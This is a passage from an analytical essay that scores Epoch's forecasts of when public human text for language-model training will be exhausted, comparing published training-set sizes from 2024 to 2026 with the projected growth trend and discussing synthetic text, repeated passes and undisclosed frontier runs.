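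Developers chose the ratios of existing models and can change them. A run at Qwen3-235B's ratio would use up the stock at 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 took. Long before that point, a developer could activate more parameters per token so that the stock would support more compute.

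## Checking the forecasts against real training sets

Epoch projected how large the largest training sets would be in a given year. Enough time has passed to check those projections against the token counts that some developers publish for their training sets. The check is incomplete because the companies with the strongest models rarely publish these counts.

Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their growth trend because OpenAI and Google had not reported the sizes of the datasets. From the training compute, they estimated about 13 trillion tokens for each, close to the biggest sets on their list. The trend of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year therefore mainly describes developers who publish their dataset sizes, and later published figures are a fair test of it. Those figures are a weaker test of the exhaustion date, which depends on the largest training run by any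 company.

### Training sets from 2024 to 2026

In 2023, the largest training sets on Epoch's list, including the one for Google's PaLM 2, held about 4 trillion tokens. Two models passed that figure in spring 2024: Databricks' DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion.

A year later the largest published set had more than doubled again. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives about 40 trillion tokens for the smaller version, Scout, and 22 trillion for the larger one, Maverick. In the same month Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. Other leading open models of the period used far fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 14.8 trillion, and Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, used 15.5 trillion.

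The largest sets from 2026 in this comparison belong to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. The company trained the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a model that reads images as well as text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens.

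Smaller developers stayed well below that. The Korean company Upstage prepared about 19.7 trillion tokens for the model described in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The American start-up Arcee used 17 trillion for its largest model, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). For two more Korean models, released in August, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the telecoms company SKT, reports 8.2 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 11.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and about 6.1 trillion for Olmo 3, two fully open models from 2025.

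The table compares the main figures with Epoch's central growth rate. The trend column starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.4 each year.

| Released | Model | Tokens | Trend at that date | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | DBRX | 12 trillion | | No breakdown |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | Public text, including code |
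| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 27 trillion | Text, including code and mathematics |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 36 trillion | Text and images, including posts from Facebook and Instagram |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion | Text, including trillions of machine-written tokens |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 45 trillion | Text, some of it rephrased by models |
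| January 2026 | Solar Open | 19.7 trillion | 69 trillion | 4.5 trillion machine-written tokens |
| February 2026 | Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 75 trillion | Perhaps two fifths machine-written |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 100 trillion | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents |
| August 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 116 trillion | About 70 per cent from a collection that Nvidia published |
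| August 2026 | A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 116 trillion | Web text, code, books, machine-written text |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 124 trillion | One eighth images with text; some sources repeated |

The list is not exhaustive, and a larger set from another developer would change the comparison. In this list, the largest set matched Epoch's trend in April 2025 but was about a third of the size the trend gives for September 2026. The record size tripled in the 29 months from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a growth rate of 1.6 times (0.20 orders of magnitude) a year. Nearly all of that growth came in the first twelve months, and the record rose by only an eighth in the 17 months from Scout to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

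DeepSeek's training sets grew faster, from 14.8 trillion tokens to 45 trillion in 21 months, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. That is at the low end of Epoch's interval for the growth rate. Looking at a single developer avoids differences between companies, but DeepSeek's series has only three points, and the last one includes images.

### What the counts contain

Epoch counts distinct tokens of public human text, while developers usually publish the number of tokens the model read in training, whatever their origin.

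Machine-written text makes up a growing part of these totals. DatologyAI, the company that assembled Arcee's training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion were code. Arcee drew Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. If the mixture included everything DatologyAI generated, people wrote only about 10 trillion of the 17 trillion. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens for Solar Open, mainly because good Korean text is scarce, and machine-written text reached 64 per cent of the mixture in the later phases of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six open models released in November, puts the machine-written part of their pretraining text at about 10 trillion tokens, two thirds the size of Llama 3's whole dataset.

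DeepSeek instead removed the output of weaker models and poor machine translations from the training data for V4.1-Flash. It calls such text "implicit duplication", because it mostly restates information the collection already contains, and warns that it may do harm over a long training run. This fits the finding of Qin and colleagues that rewritten pages add little for large models. DeepSeek says it is still testing methods for producing machine-written text on a large scale later.

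Repetition also inflates the counts. DeepSeek assigns each source a number of passes, so its 45 trillion tokens count a page as many times as the model read it. When a document appeared in both its text and image collections, DeepSeek kept the version with images and gave it the higher number of passes. The company does not publish the numbers of passes. The ratio of text to mixed image-and-text data was 7 to 1, so about 39 trillion of the tokens were pure text. If the model read the average page twice, the distinct text would be about 20 trillion tokens.

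Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Motif's tokenizer can treat several words as a single token, so the 12.5 trillion tokens in Motif's training set would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers its developers compared. At Epoch's growth rate, a difference of a fifth amounts to two and a half months of growth. The choice of tokenizer matters much less than repetition or machine-written text, either of which could halve the figure for a given model.

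These corrections all lower the amount of human text counted in the recent sets. Llama 3 and DBRX probably need smaller corrections, because large-scale rewriting of web pages was only starting in early 2024. The amount of distinct human text in training sets has therefore probably grown by less than 1.6 times a year, and possibly by much less.

### The 2022 forecast

On size alone, the November 2022 forecast did very well. DBRX's training set exceeded the estimated 11 trillion tokens of high-quality text in March 2024, between the forecast's two medians of early and mid-2024.

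But nobody had used up the text that the forecasters had counted. Their estimate of 11 trillion tokens assumed that books, scientific papers and code made up 30 to 50 per cent of the total, so a matching dataset would have needed 3 to 5.5 trillion tokens of these. The large datasets of 2024 were mostly filtered web text. Developers had reached that size by including more web pages than the 2022 method allowed, and the quality experiments with RefinedWeb and DCLM had given them good reason to.

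Training sets also exceeded Epoch's estimate of the stock of text. The top of its 90 per cent interval was 17 trillion words, or about 21 trillion tokens, and both Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout went well past that in April 2025. If useful text had run out in 2024, OpenAI's pretraining losses probably would not have fallen as fast as they did in 2026.

Demand also grew faster than the forecasters expected. Their central inputs give 6 to 7 trillion tokens for spring 2024, less than half of what Meta used. The published date was about a year earlier than those inputs implied, which happened to offset the low growth rate. The date was therefore right partly by luck, and the prediction of a shortage of good text from the middle of the decade was wrong.

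The same paper's date for low-quality text has received much less attention and is holding up better. The stock of that text is roughly 460 trillion tokens, ten times DeepSeek's 45 trillion. If the largest published training set keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, it will reach that size in late 2031, close to the 2032 date projected from the historical trend.

### The 2024 forecast so far

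The June 2024 forecast can't be fully scored yet because its interval runs from 2026 to 2032, but its growth projections can already be compared with real training sets. The historical trend implies that the largest training set will have about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026, while the compute-based projection gives about 93 trillion. The forecast weights the two equally, so its central estimate is somewhere near 120 trillion.

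The largest published set is less than two fifths of that. It is also below the 77 trillion tokens that the largest set would have reached by now at 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, the slow end of Epoch's growth interval. Excluding the images and the repeated passes widens the gap.

The shortfall is strong evidence against the forecast growth rate but only weak evidence against the forecast dates. The 80 per cent interval opens in 2026, which leaves only about a 10 per cent chance of exhaustion in earlier years, and the interval's first year was always likely to pass without it. The shortfall does change the expected date from here. The gap between 45 trillion and 400 trillion tokens is 0.95 orders of magnitude. Datasets will close it in spring 2029 if they return to Epoch's growth rate, or in the middle of 2031 if they keep to the rate of the last two and a half years. The later date is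 still inside the interval but three years after the median.

The forecast was conditional on past growth continuing, and published training sets have not kept up that growth. Defending the forecast on those grounds makes it less useful, because readers wanted to know whether developers would run into the limit. The defense also doesn't cover the growth rate itself, since the forecast gave an interval for that rate and the record now falls outside it.

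The largest published training sets nearly stopped growing after April 2025, possibly because they had reached the end of the text that developers consider good. DeepSeek's papers are consistent with this explanation. V4-Pro activates nearly four times as many parameters for each token as V4-Flash, so it used nearly four times the compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have trained on much more text, but it trained on only 3 per cent more. The size of the text collection seems to have set the length of both runs. Arcee also trained two smaller models of different sizes on an identical mixture of 10 trillion tokens. Epoch's estimate of 100 trillion good tokens falls to between 25 and 66 trillion under the stricter DCLM filter, in which case a distinct set of 39 trillion would be most of the good text that exists.

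The case against scarcity is stronger, at least for these developers. V4-Flash read about 2,500 tokens for each active parameter and V4.1-Flash about 2,800, more than a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. A company short of text would use fewer tokens per parameter. DeepSeek wanted models that are cheap to run, and it used more text to get them. It reports that the V4.1-Flash base model does about as well on general tests as V4-Pro, with a third of the total parameters. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 36 per cent more tokens than V4-Pro but used less than half the compute, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP against about 10^25 by the usual formula.

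Some experiments suggest that the quality of a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on its total parameters. If so, the relevant figure for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, is only 21 training tokens per parameter. That is almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio, and a larger model of the same design would need more text to maintain it. The largest open models may therefore be closer to the limit of public text than they appear when only active parameters are counted, while the small ones are far from it.

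Other signs of scarcity are indirect. In June 2025, for example, a US court described how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books to scan for training. The purchase shows that the company wanted text the web does not supply, but we would expect that whether or not good web pages were running out.

### The companies that publish nothing

DeepSeek has much less computing power than the leading American companies, so its training sets may not be representative of theirs. In 2024 the open developers' figures were a good guide to the leading companies' training sets, since Epoch's estimate of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fell between the figures for DBRX and Llama 3. But the largest known training run, for Grok 4, has since used about 50 times the compute of V4-Pro's pretraining.

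The best evidence on a leading company's recent training runs is Anthropic's statement on 4 December 2026, made by both Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that some models took well under 10^26. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them had some downside for Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. The compute used for reading text was therefore lower still.

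Rearranging the compute-ceiling formula gives √(rC/6) tokens for a run of C FLOP that trains on r tokens per active parameter. The table applies this to three amounts of compute: Anthropic's upper limit, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, gave the last figure as a guess for a large Anthropic run in 2027.

| Tokens per active parameter | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
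|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule, conventional model) | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 71 trillion |
| 60 | 32 trillion | 71 trillion | 122 trillion |
| 120 | 45 trillion | 100 trillion | 173 trillion |
| 400 (DeepSeek-V3) | 82 trillion | 183 trillion | 316 trillion |
| 1,640 (Qwen3-235B) | 165 trillion | 370 trillion | 640 trillion |

A conventional, compute-optimal Claude model below the limit would have been trained on little more text than Llama 3 was in 2024. To match the 120 to 150 trillion tokens that Epoch's projections imply for today, it would have needed 860 to 1,350 training tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek reaches such ratios only in its small, cheap models, and a company with Anthropic's computing budget has less reason to train that way.

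Kaplan's one-sentence disclosure led Nesov, an outsider, to cut his estimate of the training tokens by about two thirds. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. In his reply to Kaplan's statement, he revised this to about a quarter of the compute, 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. Both estimates are guesses, inferred partly from what Anthropic charges for its models, but the difference between them is more than a year of growth at Epoch's rate.

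Nesov points out that, because of the word "most", the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies also release several models from one pretraining run, so most releases can come from a minority of runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, although their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Three such releases may need no more text than one. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining finished models, which would increase the number of tokens those models are trained on.

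Anthropic may not be typical either. McCandlish said that it cannot see other developers' figures but believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, its rivals use more compute and probably more text for models of similar strength. OpenAI, Google and xAI have made no comparable statement about their 2026 models. Grok 4 was released in July 2025. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with its compute would have trained on only 41 trillion tokens, and fewer if xAI spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio, the run would have used 183 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's trend for December 2026.

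One model from a leading company, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, may already have passed the trend. Epoch lists 150 trillion training tokens for it, three times the roughly 47 trillion that the trend gives for its release date. OpenAI said only that the dataset held trillions of tokens, but it did publish the training time, 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed, that is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model activates only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so it could have processed about 120 trillion tokens with that much computation. Epoch's figure looks like the result of a similar calculation.

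That number is an upper limit on the amount of distinct human text, and the true amount is probably far lower. The number includes repeated pages, machine-written tokens and, if OpenAI counted all of training, the tokens that the model generated for itself during reinforcement learning. The chips may also have run well below half speed. If the entry measured distinct human text, one of OpenAI's smaller models would already have used more than the 100 trillion good tokens that Epoch estimates for the indexed web, which is hard to believe. The entry is better evidence of how many tokens a company is willing to process than of how much human text it has.

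The undisclosed training runs could have used anywhere from fewer than DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens to several times that number. Anthropic's statement makes the lower part of that range more likely for its own runs, but the range is as wide as before for the other two or three companies that matter most.

### What would count by the end of 2028

To reach 400 trillion tokens by the end of 2028, the largest published dataset would have to grow from 45 trillion now by a factor of 2.6 a year, slightly faster than Epoch's central rate. At that pace it would pass 150 trillion around the end of 2027. Published datasets of that size, made mostly of human text, would be good evidence for the median forecast. If the largest is still below 100 trillion at the end of 2028, the median forecast will have been wrong, because exhaustion would be at least another year and a half away at Epoch's rate. The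 whole forecast interval would be in doubt only if datasets grew by less than a factor of about 1.4 a year, since they would then not reach 400 trillion until after 2032.

A developer that reaches the limit is unlikely to announce a dataset of 400 trillion tokens, because the effective stock includes the value of repeated reading. A run that exhausted it would look more like 100 trillion distinct tokens, each read about five times, and the developer might publish either the distinct count or the total. If the 39 trillion tokens of pure text in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are distinct, they would already be two fifths of the good text on the indexed web. A set growing 1.6 times a year from there would include all of that text by autumn 2028, the same year as Epoch's median despite the slower growth. If the 39 trillion includes repeated reading, it is a tenth of the effective stock.

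Changes in training practice would also be evidence that good text is running out for the largest runs. In a shortage, developers would make more passes over the same pages, add parameters without adding text, and accept pages they now discard. They would also use a larger share of machine-written text, but that alone would be weak evidence, because developers already use such text when they have plenty of human writing.

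The forecasts would be much easier to score if developers published the number of distinct human tokens in a training set and the average number of passes over them. DeepSeek must have both figures, since it sets the number of passes for each source. One such disclosure from a frontier developer would reduce the uncertainty about demand more than another dozen totals like those in the first table.
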